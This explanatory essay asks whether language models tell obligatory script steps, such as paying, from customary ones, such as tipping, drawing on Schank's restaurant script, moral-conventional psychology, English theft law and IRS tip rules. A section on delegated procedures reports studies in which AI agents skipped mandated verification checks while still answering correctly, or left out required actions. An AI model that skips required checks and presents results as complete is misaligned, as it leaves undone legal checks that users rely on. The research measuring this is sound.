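# Whether AI models separate obligatory steps from customary ones

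## Scripts, steps and what it would mean to tell them apart

A shopper at a supermarket usually takes a basket, fills it, queues at the till, pays, thanks the cashier and leaves. Psychologists and AI researchers call knowledge of such a sequence a script, and each event in it a step. Some steps are obligatory, meaning that law, morality or an enforced social rule requires them and skipping one is a violation. Others are customary, meaning that people usually take them but can skip them without violating anything. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and software agents, learn most of what they know about shopping and other routines from text, whose writers mostly describe what people did and seldom say what they had to do. Researchers can test whether the models nevertheless distinguish obligatory steps from customary ones, but defining what a test would have to show takes some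 care.

Imagining a step left out is a rough way to tell what kind of step it is. Nobody minds if a shopper carries two lemons to the till without a basket, but one who walks out without paying has stolen the lemons rather than bought them. Jumping the queue is legal in most places, but the people in it will object, and everyone there expects them to, which makes queuing a social norm and more than a habit. Thanks are harder to classify, because silence at the till goes unnoticed in some shops and seems rude in others. Nobody has to leave until the shop closes. A shopper who takes nothing off the shelves breaks no rule but doesn't get the lemons. So the goal, a definition, law, morality or a social norm may require a step, and sometimes nothing does.

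How often people mention a step is a poor guide to whether it is obligatory or customary. In *Scripts in Memory for Text*, Bower, Black and Turner (1979) asked Stanford undergraduates to list the actions in everyday activities, and 37 of them wrote about grocery shopping. Most of these students named entering the store, getting a cart, picking out items, waiting in line, watching the cashier ring up the goods, paying and leaving. The list therefore groups paying with watching the cashier, which is optional. Thanking the cashier is missing from the published list, which means that fewer than a quarter of the students wrote it down. These answers fit the paper's sample instructions, which were to list what people "generally do".

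### The restaurant script

Scripts came into AI in the 1970s to explain how readers understand what stories leave out. If a man in a story orders a hamburger and then complains to "the waitress", readers aren't puzzled, even though the story hasn't introduced a waitress. In *Using Knowledge to Understand* (1975), Schank proposed that readers fill such gaps from a script, a causal chain describing "the normal sequence of things in a familiar situation". The chain is causal because each action sets up the next. For example, the customer has to have a menu before reading it, and has to order before the food comes. A script also has roles, and is written from the point of view of one of them. Schank's example was a restaurant as the customer sees it. A slightly shortened version in plain words follows.

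**Roles:** customer, waitress, chef, cashier
**Reason for going:** to get food, and so be less hungry and more content

| Scene | What the customer does |
|---|---|
| Entering | walks in, looks for a table, goes over to it, sits |
| Ordering | gets a menu, reads it, chooses, tells the waitress |
| Eating | gets the food, eats it |
| Exiting | asks for the check, tips the waitress, goes over to the cashier, pays, walks out |

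In the original script, each action has a label from a small set of basic acts, such as PTRANS for going somewhere, INGEST for eating and ATRANS for handing something over. Tipping and paying the bill are both labelled ATRANS, so in this notation a customer who doesn't tip omits the same kind of act as one who doesn't pay the bill.

Schank singled out eating and paying as the "crucial parts" that define the restaurant script, and allowed everything else to vary (in a cafeteria, customers pick up the food themselves). This comes close to marking payment as obligatory, but it puts eating in the same category, and a customer who pays for soup and leaves it untouched has wronged nobody.

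The distinction between obligatory and customary steps matters more for some uses of scripts than for others. Schank and Abelson (1975), in *Scripts, Plans and Knowledge*, presented scripts as knowledge about mundane situations that a program called SAM could use to understand stories. Bower and colleagues list two uses that people have for scripts, which are following somebody else's outing and planning and carrying out their own. The distinction hardly matters for following a story. A reader who hears that John ordered lasagna, paid and left will assume that John ate it, because that is what usually happens. A customer with ten minutes before a train needs to know which steps can be skipped.

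### How language models pick up scripts

A language model learns scripts during pre-training, the first stage of its training, which OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) describes as a process of predicting the next word in huge amounts of text. Much of that text comes from web pages and books. *The Deontic Gap* (2026), a study of how models use the language of obligation, notes that the disclosed data behind the Llama models consists mostly of web scrapes, with books added. Whenever a prediction is off, the training algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections inside the network. After many passages in which people order, then eat, then pay, the network predicts those events in that order, because doing so improves its guesses at the next word. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) tested five early models for something similar, by checking whether they gave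 plausible descriptions of events, such as a teacher buying a laptop, a higher probability than implausible ones, and found substantial knowledge of events. But a model can learn to predict words without registering whether a step is required or customary. "She paid and left" and "she tipped and left" are equally good training material. OpenAI points out that pre-training text has no labels marking statements as true or false. It also has no labels marking steps as required or customary.

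A model could still learn indirectly which steps are obligatory, since people write about shoplifters in court and about customers who failed to tip. But a writer describing a lunch has no reason to explain which parts were compulsory, and researchers who study scripts often don't explain it either. *What do Large Language Models Learn about Scripts?* (2021) opens with someone who went to a restaurant for lunch, and observes that script knowledge lets us infer that this person paid for the meal and tipped the waiter. Both inferences are reasonable, but the opening doesn't distinguish the payment for the meal, which was owed, from the tip, which was customary.

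The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how, after pre-training, developers post-train a model on chosen examples and reward it for outputs that people prefer. This might supply some of the missing "should". In *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) compared 120 models before and after post-training on how well they predicted 10,050 decisions that people had made in bargaining and other multi-round games. The version without post-training predicted people better in 213 of 235 comparisons. Shapira and colleagues explain that post-training pulls a model towards behaviour people endorse and away from behaviour they exhibit. In one-shot games, where people stay closer to what game theory recommends, the post-trained models predicted better.

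This is not evidence that post-training teaches models which steps are obligatory, because people endorse many things that nobody has to do. A rater who prefers an answer that mentions both paying the cashier and thanking her rewards both steps in the same way.

### What "the model represents the difference" can mean

The claim that a model represents the difference between paying and taking a basket could be about its answers, its actions, or its internal activity. Evidence that would settle one version of the claim leaves the others mostly open.

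On one reading, the claim that a model separates obligatory steps from customary ones is about its answers. It means that the model correctly answers questions such as "May I leave the shop without having taken a basket?" and "May I leave without having paid?" To support the claim, a tester needs correct replies to many such questions, covering both common steps that are optional and rare steps that are compulsory, such as showing identification to buy certain medicines. Otherwise the model can score well by equating "common" with "compulsory". Even with this range of questions, some correct replies will come from stock phrases. Many signs tell customers to pay before leaving, and a model that has learned only that phrase will fail on routines that have no such signs.

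In terms of action, telling obligatory steps from customary ones means treating them differently while carrying out a routine, such as paying and taking a basket when shopping. Watching a model do everything properly is no evidence of this, because an agent that copies the whole script will also pay and take a basket every time. The tester has to make the steps difficult or inconvenient, for example when the baskets have run out, the card reader is broken, or the user is in a hurry. Ideally, the agent readily goes without the basket but won't skip the payment.

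The claim about internal activity is the hardest to make precise. As a model processes text, its network produces long lists of numbers called activations, and researchers can train a simple classifier, called a probe, to detect a property from them. If a probe can sort obligatory from customary steps in routines that were not in its training examples, the activations carry information that separates the two. Whether the model therefore "represents" the difference depends on what the word means. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) reviews its meanings in philosophy, neuroscience and computer science, and distinguishes states that merely carry information, states whose information is useful or in a form the system could use, and states that the system actually uses. A successful probe does not show that the model uses the information. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations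 in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) sets a stricter standard, under which the model must use the information and the state must be capable of being wrong. For the restaurant script, a researcher might meet that standard by finding the relevant state, pushing it towards "obligatory" while the model reads about the tip, and observing that the model then treats the tip as obligatory.

Probes can mislead even about what information a model contains. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses probes for truth that failed on negated sentences, apparently because they had learned some other feature that correlated with truth in their training examples. Obligatory script steps also have many correlated features. They tend to involve money, documents or officials, and a probe could sort steps quite well by those alone.

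In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) show how to check whether a model uses what a probe reads. They took a probe for true and false statements on Gemma-2-9B, a small Google model, broke the model's activations into thousands of component features, and removed some of these to see whether the model's answers changed. Removing features that mattered both to the probe and to the model's output flipped the answer on 13% to 27% of statements, depending on how many were removed. Removing an equal number of features that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%. In repeat runs with five random seeds the gap was smaller, about 10.5% for the shared features and 5.9% for the probe-only ones, so removing the probe-only features still had some effect. Even so, a probe evidently can rely on activity that has little effect on the model's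 behaviour.

Other experiments show that a model's answers, actions and internal activity can disagree, although they used trivia questions, mazes and gambling problems rather than everyday routines. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on the internal activity of three small models to judge candidate answers to factual questions. It ranked correct answers above wrong ones better than any score they computed from the models' output probabilities. The relative advantage averaged 40%, ranging from 14% for one model to 57% for another. On 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the right answer first even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. If the same is true of obligation, a model could internally distinguish obligatory steps from customary ones and still fail a test that asks about the difference.

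A model can also answer correctly and then act against its answer. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, had a model find its way through a small maze drawn in text. In three failures they give as illustrations, the model correctly reported that the way ahead was blocked, then walked into the wall anyway. Three cases establish only that this happens, and the reports came from separate queries, so the model did not have its own report in front of it when it moved. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) avoids that weakness by having a model first work out, by a standard formula, which of several gambles to try next, and then choose one. Its working pointed to the right gamble 89% of the time, but even then it often chose a different one. For scripts, this means that a model that correctly answers questions about paying may still skip the payment.

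### Which steps an assistant may drop

The distinction matters in practice because people now delegate procedures to these models. An assistant that vets a new business customer works through a list of steps, and sooner or later a tool fails, the user wants the result faster, or the answer already looks obvious. The assistant then has to work out which steps it may drop. Mistaking a customary step for an obligatory one wastes a little time, but the opposite mistake may leave a legal check undone even though the result looks fine.

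Agents sometimes skip steps they were instructed to take. Schabert and Peters (2026), in *One Step at a Time*, gave four models written procedures from industry that used MUST, SHOULD and MAY to show how binding each instruction was, and logged which tools the agents used. When verifying businesses, each model reached between 31% and 49% of its correct answers without making any of the prescribed checks. The results for that task were unusually bad. Across twelve kinds of procedure together, agents skipped most of the procedure and still answered correctly in 2.1% to 4.5% of trials.

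Models often omit steps elsewhere too. *MANTRA* (2026), which generates compliance tests from procedural manuals, tested six models and sorted 10,895 failed checks by cause. In 76% of them, the model had left out a required action or a step that determines the order of other steps. *Read and Ignore* (2026) lists omitted work among the main near-term risks it observed when agents handled public-service tasks. Agents with discretion read the records and then did nothing, while agents with an explicit instruction acted without reading them.

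Counts like these don't show why an agent skipped a check. It may have taken the check for a formality or lost track of it, and the log would look the same. Good compliance is ambiguous too. Schabert and Peters reduced unchecked correct answers to 0.2–0.3% of trials by having a server release each step only after the agent reported finishing the previous one. These agents would presumably have carried out a pointless step just as faithfully, since the server gave them little chance to skip anything.

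## Sorting the steps of a procedure by what requires them

Before a tester can score a model's answers about which steps it may skip, someone has to work out the right answer for each step, which is harder than it looks. Two careful people labelling the steps of a supermarket trip will agree about paying and about taking a basket but disagree about thanking the cashier, perhaps because one is imagining a village shop and the other a self-checkout. It helps if both ask the same questions about every step and write down their assumptions.

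### Six questions

Labellers start by noting whose routine it is, what that person wants from it and where it happens. They then imagine one step missing, keep everything else as it was, and ask:

1. Does the goal fail without the step? If so, the step is goal-necessary, like picking up the lemons.
2. Does the act stop counting as that act? If so, a definition requires the step, as the definition of buying requires payment.
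3. Is skipping it illegal?
4. Is skipping it wrong even if no rule forbids it?
5. Would other people disapprove?
6. Is skipping it only unusual?

A step is obligatory if the answer to question 3, 4 or 5 is yes. A yes to question 1 or 2 alone is not enough. A step is customary if the first five answers are all no but people usually take it.

Labellers should answer every question, even after a yes, and record all the answers, since several things can require the same step. For paying for lemons, the answer to questions 2 to 5 is yes. The order of the questions mainly reduces argument. Labellers can usually settle the first two from a description of the routine and the third from a statute book, so they have less left to disagree about when they reach the questions about other people's opinions.

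Most early mistakes come from a loosely worded goal. If the goal is to buy lemons, paying is part of the goal, and the first two questions become the same. It's cleaner to write the goal as the result the person wants, which is to have lemons in the kitchen. Paying is then not goal-necessary, because the person could steal the lemons, and question 2 covers buying.

Whether a step is obligatory also depends on how specifically it is described. "Pay" is obligatory, but "pay by card" usually isn't, because the shopper could use cash. The shopper has to pay only if they take the goods. Someone who puts the lemons back owes nothing, so the labeller has to keep the rest of the routine fixed when removing one step.

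A step's category can also depend on a person's role. In England a cashier may not sell wine to anyone under 18, and asks young-looking customers for identification. A 25-year-old who refuses to show it breaks no law but doesn't get the wine. Showing identification is therefore goal-necessary for the customer, while the legal duty falls on the seller.

### What the law requires: the bill and the tip

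In England and Wales, section 3 of the Theft Act 1978 covers leaving a restaurant without paying the bill. A person commits an offence if they know that payment on the spot "is required or expected", dishonestly make off without paying, and intend to avoid paying the amount due. The maximum sentence is two years in prison. The Crown Prosecution Service's *Theft Act Offences*, which is guidance for prosecutors, explains that section 3 filled a gap in ordinary theft law. A diner who means from the start not to pay steals the food, but one who decides this after eating does not, because by then the food no longer belongs to anyone else.

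A customer who forgets to pay isn't dishonest and commits no offence under section 3, so the label should read "illegal to skip on purpose". The word "expected" doesn't seem to make tipping a legal duty, even though many waiters expect a tip. The offence also requires an intent to avoid paying "the amount due", and on a natural reading a tip that the customer is free to withhold isn't due.

The label also needs to specify a jurisdiction. Section 3 does not extend to Scotland, so a labeller would have to check separately what law covers the same diner there. Ireland has a matching offence, with the same phrase "required or expected", in its Criminal Justice (Theft and Fraud Offences) Act, 2001.

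For tips, the most usable official test comes from a tax office. In a fact sheet for employers, the IRS (2015), the US tax authority, lists four factors that separate a tip from a service charge:

- the customer pays free from compulsion;
- the customer has an unrestricted right to decide the amount;
- nobody negotiates the payment and the employer's policy doesn't dictate it;
- the customer generally decides who gets it.

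If any factor is missing, the payment may be a service charge. A later IRS fact sheet, *Reporting Tips versus Service Charges*, is firmer and states that normally all four must apply. The restaurant's name for the payment doesn't determine how it is classified. An automatic gratuity on a large party's bill, for example, is a service charge. A labeller or model that relies on the word "gratuity" will therefore put compulsory and voluntary payments in the same class.

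In April 2026 the IRS issued a fuller test in *Occupations That Customarily and Regularly Received Tips; Definition of Qualified Tips* (2026), to administer a new income tax deduction for tips. A payment passes only if the customer can refuse it without any consequence, including a change in the scope or cost of the service. When a card reader suggests a percentage, the tip passes if the customer can lower it to zero. A tip fails if the contract charges more to customers who won't agree to it.

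The same regulation has a separate test for custom. Only workers in occupations that "customarily and regularly" received tips can claim the deduction, and officials relied largely on counts to identify those occupations, chiefly the share of people in each job who reported at least $100 a year in tips. They used frequency to decide which occupations qualify, but a payment counts as a tip only if it is voluntary. Anyone labelling the steps of a script likewise needs one column for how often a step occurs and another for whether it is required.

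Their figures also show that frequency in records can mislead. In 2023, 17.4% of parking and valet attendants reported tips of that size, compared with 0.7% of workers in the job category that includes gas pump attendants, who are also on the list. These percentages come from tax forms that leave out independent contractors, such as many rideshare drivers, so the officials also used survey data and other sources.

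### Social norms and mere regularities

An American waiter who gets no tip has no legal claim on the customer, but will very likely think badly of them, and the customer's friends may too. For tipping, the answer is therefore no to question 3 and yes to question 5, so calling it merely customary is too simple.

Question 5 needs a definition of a social norm, and the most useful one here comes from the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri. *The Grammar of Society* (2006) describes a social norm as a rule that people know of and prefer to follow if they believe two things. The first is that enough other people follow it, which Bicchieri calls an empirical expectation. The second is that enough other people expect them to follow it, and may punish them if they don't, which is a normative expectation.

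Queuing meets both conditions, because shoppers see others waiting in line and know that those others will object if they push in. Taking a basket meets only the first, and seeing others take baskets has little effect on whether a shopper takes one. A shopper with twelve things to carry would want a basket even if nobody else took one, whereas a shopper who kept queuing after everyone else had stopped might never reach the till, and would probably start pushing too. Basket-taking is a mere regularity, something many people do, each for their own convenience.

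One of the two expectations can also hold without the other. In a car park full of abandoned trolleys, shoppers may all think that people ought to return their trolleys, but see that hardly anyone does. On Bicchieri's account, somebody who is willing to return a trolley only if both expectations hold then has no reason to do it. Labellers should ask separately what most people do and what most people think one should do, because counting returned trolleys would miss the shared belief, and asking only about good manners would miss how few people act on it.

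Tipping shows how much the right label for a step can depend on the country. At American restaurants with table service, diners generally tip and expect others to think they should. In Japan, diners generally don't tip, and waiters don't expect it. Britain is somewhere in between, with many restaurants adding an optional service charge. If a script lists "tip the waitress" without naming a country, that step has no single correct label.

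### Telling a moral rule from a social one

People disapprove of both theft and queue-jumping, so disapproval alone can't separate question 4 from question 5. The standard tools for separating them come from the psychologist Elliot Turiel, who from the 1970s studied whether young children distinguish hitting a classmate from wearing pyjamas to school. Turiel treated hitting as a moral violation and wearing pyjamas as a conventional one, a breach of local custom that people find odd or rude but not immoral.

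The word "conventional" is a poor fit here. The philosopher Nelson Goodman, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention*, called it "flagrantly and intricately ambiguous" because it can mean what is usual or what is invented and optional. In Turiel's sense, a conventional rule is still a rule, whereas taking a basket neither follows nor breaks a convention.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction* describes a typical experiment, in which a child hears a short story about a misdeed and says whether it was wrong. The experimenter then asks whether the act would be all right if the teacher said there was no rule against it, to test dependence on authority, and whether it would be all right in another school or country, to test generality. Many versions also ask how serious the misdeed is and why it is wrong. Most participants answered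 that hitting and stealing would be wrong whatever the teacher said and wherever they happened, and gave the harm as the reason. They answered that chewing gum in class or calling a teacher by her first name was wrong only if the rules prohibited it. Most children made this distinction by their fourth birthday.

These questions also apply fairly well to shops. Queuing depends on a local rule, since walking past people who are still choosing is fine if a bakery tells customers to come forward when they're ready. Stealing is wrong regardless of local rules, and Royzman and colleagues (2011) list it among the acts whose wrongness people see as "socially transcendent", meaning largely independent of what any particular society has decided.

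For question 4, the authority question, labellers should imagine the rule-maker withdrawing the rule, not the person who is owed the duty waiving it. If Parliament repealed the law of theft, most people would presumably still think it wrong to walk off with the lemons. If the shopkeeper tells a customer to take them for free, taking them isn't wrong, because she has given up something the customer owed her. A labeller who mistook this for a change of rule would class paying as dependent on authority, like a dress code.

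#### The objection from whipping and spanking

The experiments with children suggested that the answers form a package: people judge a harmful act to be serious, wrong everywhere and wrong whatever the authorities say, or they judge a breach of convention to be none of these. Kelly, Stich and colleagues (2007), in *Harm, Affect, and the Moral/Conventional Distinction*, doubted this, because nearly all the harmful acts in earlier studies were things that happen in a schoolyard, even when the participants were imprisoned murderers. They ran an online survey of 1,635 adults with some harsher cases. Each person read one scenario in two versions, and judged in both whether the act was OK. In six of the nine scenario sets, the versions differed in whether an authority had prohibited the harm:

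| Harmful act | OK when not prohibited | OK when prohibited |
|---|---|---|
| Physically abusing commandos in training | 58% | 9% |
| Hitting, at school | 52% | 14% |
| A teacher spanking a violent pupil | 44% | 5% |
| Whipping a sailor | 22% | 6% |
| Abusing a prisoner | 15% | 1% |
| Pulling hair, at school | 14% | 4% |

Participants' judgments also failed to generalize across time. Many accepted an officer whipping a drunken sailor 300 years ago but rejected the same punishment on a modern ship. So harm does not reliably come with the other expected features.

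These results are strong evidence against the claim that the answers nearly always go together. They are weaker evidence that people regard harm as a matter of etiquette, since in four of the six scenarios most people still objected when nothing prohibited the act. The order of the two versions affected the answers in all but three scenarios, and Kelly and colleagues did not know how to interpret that.

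Rosas (2012), in *Mistakes to Avoid in Attacking the Moral/Conventional Distinction*, argued that the survey had mixed two questions. When a teacher permits hitting, two rules apply to the same act, a moral one against harm and a local one that the teacher controls. Someone who answers "OK" may mean only that hitting no longer breaks the school's rule. In four scenarios the victim had also done something wrong, and people may think authorities can decide about punishment without thinking they can decide about harming the innocent. Together these explanations cover seven of the nine scenario sets, though not the one on slavery. They remain conjectures because Rosas ran no new experiment, but a survey could easily ask first whether the act breaks the authority's rule and then whether it is wrong in any other sense.

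Sousa, Holbrook and Piazza proposed instead that people give the moral pattern of responses to harmful acts when they see them as unjust or as violating someone's rights. When they repeated part of the survey, 16% of participants condemned whipping on a modern ship but accepted it in the past, compared with 41% in the original. Stich, Fessler and Kelly (2009) replied in *On the Morality of Harm* that even the lower figure contradicts the claim they had attacked. They also pointed out that many rights are local. At the time, a 15-year-old who passed the test could drive in New Zealand but not in India, and New Zealand has since raised its minimum age to 16. Routines can also create local rights. A customer in a shop with a queue has a real right to be served in turn, but the owner could end that right tomorrow by switching to an appointment book.

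The psychologist and philosopher Shaun Nichols found an apparent exception in the other direction. He asked people about a dinner guest who spits in his water before drinking it. This looks like bad table manners, yet participants tended to judge it wrong even if the hosts allowed it. When Royzman and two colleagues repeated the experiment and asked whether the spitting affected anyone badly, 71% said it did, so many participants may have been judging a harm to the other guests.

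The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the dispute as open, and some philosophers would drop the distinction. Sackris, in *Dissolving the Moral-Conventional Distinction*, draws on work suggesting that moral judgment isn't a distinct kind of judgment. A labeller can separate obligatory steps from customary ones without settling the dispute, because a moral rule and a social norm both make a step obligatory. An error between questions 4 and 5 therefore changes the reason on the label, but the step is still labelled obligatory.

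The dispute is still a reason to record authority, generality, seriousness and reason separately rather than reduce Turiel's questions to one word. Seriousness is the least reliable guide to whether a rule is moral. In an experiment that Elizabeth Fitton and Ann Dowker presented in 2002, children no longer distinguished moral from conventional violations when the two were equally serious. A test that compares murder with wearing pyjamas may therefore measure only how bad each one sounds.

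### Twelve steps with their labels

In the table, the shopper wants groceries and the diner wants a meal. The shop is in England, and so is the restaurant unless the row names another country.

| Step | What requires it | Obligatory? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking a basket | Nothing | No | Hands or a bag will do, and nobody minds |
| Picking out the lemons | Goal | No | Without this there are no lemons, but no wrong either |
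| Waiting in the queue | Social norm | Yes | The people in it expect it and object to pushing in |
| Showing identification for wine when asked | Goal | Not for the shopper | The legal duty is the seller's |
| Paying at the till | Definition, law, morality, social norm | Yes | Taking the goods without paying is stealing, not buying |
| Paying in a shop without tills | Same as at the till | The duty is, but there is no such step | The shop charges the customer's account |
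| Thanking the cashier | Social norm or nothing | Disputed | Silence seems rude in some shops and normal in others |
| Reading the menu | Nothing | No | A regular can order from memory |
| Eating the meal | Goal | No | A diner who pays and leaves the soup has wronged nobody |
| Paying the restaurant bill | Law, morality, social norm | Yes | Section 3 covers a diner who dishonestly makes off |
| Tipping the waiter, United States | Social norm | Yes, though not by law | Others expect it, but the diner can refuse |
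| Tipping the waiter, Japan | Nothing | No | It isn't customary there either |

In the shop without tills, customers scan a phone or card at a gate, cameras and shelf sensors register what they take, and the shop charges their accounts after they walk out. To an onlooker, this looks like shoplifting. A labeller who had marked stopping at a till as obligatory would have to conclude that every customer was breaking the law.

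The customer still has a duty to pay for what they take, but different steps now fulfil it. They have to scan in with a working means of payment, which a traditional supermarket doesn't require, and mustn't hide goods from the cameras. So it is worth recording the duty once and listing the steps that fulfil it in each kind of shop. Self-checkouts, restaurant apps and hotel bills need the same treatment.

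### When labellers disagree

Some disagreements disappear when the description is more specific. If one labeller calls thanking the cashier obligatory and another calls it optional, they may have pictured different shops, and this should be checked first. Adding "at a busy station kiosk" or "in a village where the cashier knows everyone" may settle the disagreement, and the more detailed description should then replace the vague one. If they disagree about the law, someone should look it up and note the country and the date.

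Other disagreements come from different beliefs about what an act does. Richard Shweder and colleagues asked Hindus living around a temple in Bhubaneswar, India, and Americans in Chicago about a widow who eats fish two or three times a week. The Americans saw nothing wrong with it. The Indians judged it a serious transgression, and their answers to Shweder's questions suggested they saw it as a moral one. Turiel and two colleagues objected that the Indian participants believed fish would arouse the widow's sexual appetite, and that this could offend her husband's spirit and cause great suffering. On that reading, both groups condemned harm but disagreed about whether eating fish caused any. A label of "wrong" or "fine" doesn't show this difference in belief, so labellers should give a reason with every answer and name anyone they think skipping the step would hurt.

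Some people will still understand the same case, agree on the facts and give different answers, and a majority vote discards their disagreement. Jonathan Haidt and colleagues asked richer and poorer people in Philadelphia and two Brazilian cities about acts chosen to be offensive but harmless, such as eating the family dog after a car had killed it. Poorer participants were more likely to treat such acts as moral violations, and social class made much more difference than city. So a team of graduate students from one university might agree almost perfectly on which steps are mere etiquette and still be a poor guide to what other people think.

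An entry for a disputed step should give the share of labellers who chose each answer, their reasons, and where they come from. Testers can then mark a model right or wrong only on steps where people agree, and use the disputed steps to see whether it recognises the disagreement. If six out of ten labellers in Ohio find a missing thank-you rude, the entry should report that share, and a model that answers "it depends on the shop" shouldn't lose a mark.

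## What script theory said about obligation, and what its critics said

The restaurant script that Schank printed in 1975 listed acts in order but, unlike a label, had no column for marking a step as required. Schank's group at Yale also wrote programs that used scripts to read stories and answer questions about them, and one of these programs explicitly relied on what the people in a script owe each other.

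### What a program predicted after an order

The program was SAM, the Script Applier Mechanism, which had scripts for riding a bus, riding the subway and eating in a restaurant. One part of it translated each sentence of a story into the Yale notation of basic acts. *An Approach to the Organization of Mundane World Knowledge* (Cullingford, 1975) described the next part, the script applier. It looked for a matching event in a script, linked it to earlier events, filled in what the story had skipped and predicted what might follow. In one story, John goes to a restaurant, gets a menu from the hostess, orders a lobster, leaves a large tip and goes. The story doesn't mention the bill, but when asked whether John had paid it, SAM answered yes.

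Some of SAM's predictions came from obligations. Cullingford wrote that many scripts seem to entail a "sequence of mutual obligations". In the bus script, for example, the bus company contracts to take the rider somewhere in return for the fare. In the restaurant script, the obligations begin with ordering and eating, so when a customer has only walked in, SAM predicts nothing later than those steps. SAM therefore takes longer to make sense of a story in which John goes to a diner and, in the next sentence, leaves a large tip. Once John has ordered, SAM predicts that the staff will prepare and serve the food, that he will eat, and that he will pay. It doesn't predict that he will leave, because he hasn't yet met his own obligation.

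This goes further than Schank's printed script. The order creates an obligation between two parties, and the payment discharges it. A list of steps with some marked "obligatory" wouldn't record all of that.

But SAM uses the obligation mainly to predict, and its predictions don't distinguish a breach from a harmless surprise. A customer who reads the menu, dislikes the prices and leaves has wronged nobody, but SAM also fails to predict that departure, because it comes before ordering. Habit would also lead to much the same predictions as duty. Most customers who order then eat and pay before they leave, so a program that had only counted events in many restaurant visits would predict payment after an order too. The predictions would differ for a duty that seldom arises, such as handing back the extra when a cashier gives too much change, but Cullingford's examples include no such duty.

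SAM's scripts did mark some events as more important than others. Each scene has a main event, which Cullingford suggests finding by picturing the script as a network of interwoven paths. The paths narrow at the main event because nearly every route through the scene includes it. In the ordering scene, the main event is the order itself, while reading the menu is only an initial event. At a birthday party, giving presents is a main event and putting on a party hat isn't. An event that is hard to avoid in this sense is close to goal-necessary, but that doesn't make it obligatory, since a diner who can't get fed without ordering is still under no obligation to order.

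The paths themselves carry values that show roughly how normal they are:

| Value | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Default | Events SAM assumes when the story is silent | John finds a table and sits down |
| Nominal | Other usual events | The hostess gives John a menu |
| Interference and resolution | Something blocks the script, and something else clears it | John has to wait until a table is free |
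| Abort | The customer gives up and leaves | No waiter comes, so John gets angry and goes |
| Parallel | Events without important consequences | The waiter fills John's water glass |

These values run from normal to abnormal, and none of them means that a step is required. A required step could be anywhere on that scale. In one story John thanks a bus driver, and SAM classified this as a parallel event, as it did his chat with an old lady on the same bus. Cullingford calls parallel events good candidates for forgetting. On a route where passengers always thank the driver and notice when somebody doesn't, forgetting the thanks would mean losing a social norm.

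### John washes the dishes

In the longest story that SAM read, John has an obligation he can't meet. He takes a bus to New York and then the subway, where someone picks his pocket. He goes to a restaurant called Leone's and has lasagna. When the check comes, he discovers that he can't pay, and the management tells him he will have to wash dishes.

SAM took about eight minutes to turn these nine sentences into a chain of 56 events, with 39 preconditions and inferences attached. Having money is one of the main preconditions of the restaurant script, so when the check went unpaid, the script applier passed the problem to SAM's supervising program, which traced the missing money to the earlier theft. SAM then stored "unable to pay" as an interference and "wash dishes" as its resolution. In its retelling, John tells the waiter he can't pay, washes the dishes and leaves.

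Cullingford considers this interference more serious than waiting for a table, because it conflicts directly with the script's "goal/obligation structure". An unmet obligation therefore changes what SAM predicts, and here it led the program to check for a cause.

But nothing in the result marks the failure to pay as a wrong. For each part of a story, SAM records which script it used, how the main, opening and closing events turned out, and which interferences came up. It also marks "weird" events. Cullingford's examples are falling ill and having one's pocket picked, so a crime gets the same marker as an illness. John's inability to pay doesn't get the marker, because the theft explains it.

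This treatment is fair to John, who was the victim of a thief, admitted that he couldn't pay, and worked off the debt. The gap would appear if a diner had the money, ate the lasagna and slipped out through the kitchen. Cullingford gives no such story, but SAM would probably treat it as an abort path, as it did when John walked out hungry because no waiter had come. The diner who slipped out would have committed an offence in England, while the hungry one has reason to complain about the service. SAM's chains of events for the two stories would differ, since only one includes a meal. But Cullingford describes no rule that would let the program infer from an unpaid meal that somebody had been cheated. And if the story said only that John ate and left, SAM might well fill in a payment, as it did after the lobster.

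These omissions fit the purpose of the program. In *Language and Memory*, Schank (1980) looked back on a decade of work and named expectations about missing information as the basic idea behind it, scripts included. One of his examples contains the word "ought". John is furious with his wife, asks a friend for a knife, doesn't get one, and says, "I think I ought to". Schank lists six kinds of expectation that a listener has at this point. For instance, the listener expects a verb, thinks John will probably mention something violent, and thinks he may be talking about it because he wants somebody to stop him. The listener also considers what kind of person John is and what usually happens in such situations. The list doesn't include whether John ought to do it. That omission is natural, since "ought" here announces a plan more than a duty, but it shows how completely the research was about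 what comes next.

### Paying as an event and as part of a bargain

By 1981 Schank had decided that scripts stored too much in one place. For example, the old script for a plane trip included phoning for a reservation, but people easily confuse a call to an airline with a call to a hotel and presumably remember both in similar terms. In *MOPs and Learning*, Schank (1981) therefore split scripts into scenes that many routines can share, such as ordering and paying. Structures called "memory organization packets" (MOPs) put the scenes in order. The MOP for a plane trip, M-AIRPLANE, runs from check-in to collecting the bags.

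Most of these structures describe what happens in a particular sort of place, but M-CONTRACT's scenes, such as AGREE and DELIVER, can happen anywhere and take many physical forms. Schank calls such scenes societal. His evidence for them is a kind of reminding. Someone who paid a department store for a package it never delivered may be reminded of a restaurant that took payment in advance and then didn't serve the food. The two places look nothing alike, so the memories must be stored under something they share, which Schank proposes is a failed DELIVER scene in M-CONTRACT.

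Paying belongs to both kinds of structure. According to Schank, M-AIRPLANE and M-CONTRACT share a PAY scene, which is a physical event during the trip in M-AIRPLANE and something one party does for another in M-CONTRACT. He says that expectations from the two structures partly merge, and that people remember a normal payment in terms of both. The example is not fully worked out, since Schank's list of M-AIRPLANE's scenes later in the same paper doesn't include PAY. The paper sketches a theory and reports no test of it.

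Still, this is the closest the Yale theory came to separating a duty from the step that fulfils it. Schank discusses Legal Seafood, a restaurant where customers pay straight after ordering. A visitor who knows only ordinary restaurants expects the scenes in the wrong order and has to amend M-RESTAURANT. M-CONTRACT can stay as it was, because the customer still pays and the restaurant still owes a meal. The same division would work for a shop without tills, where the physical scene of paying disappears but the bargain remains. It also correctly places taking a basket in the physical routine of shopping and not in the contract.

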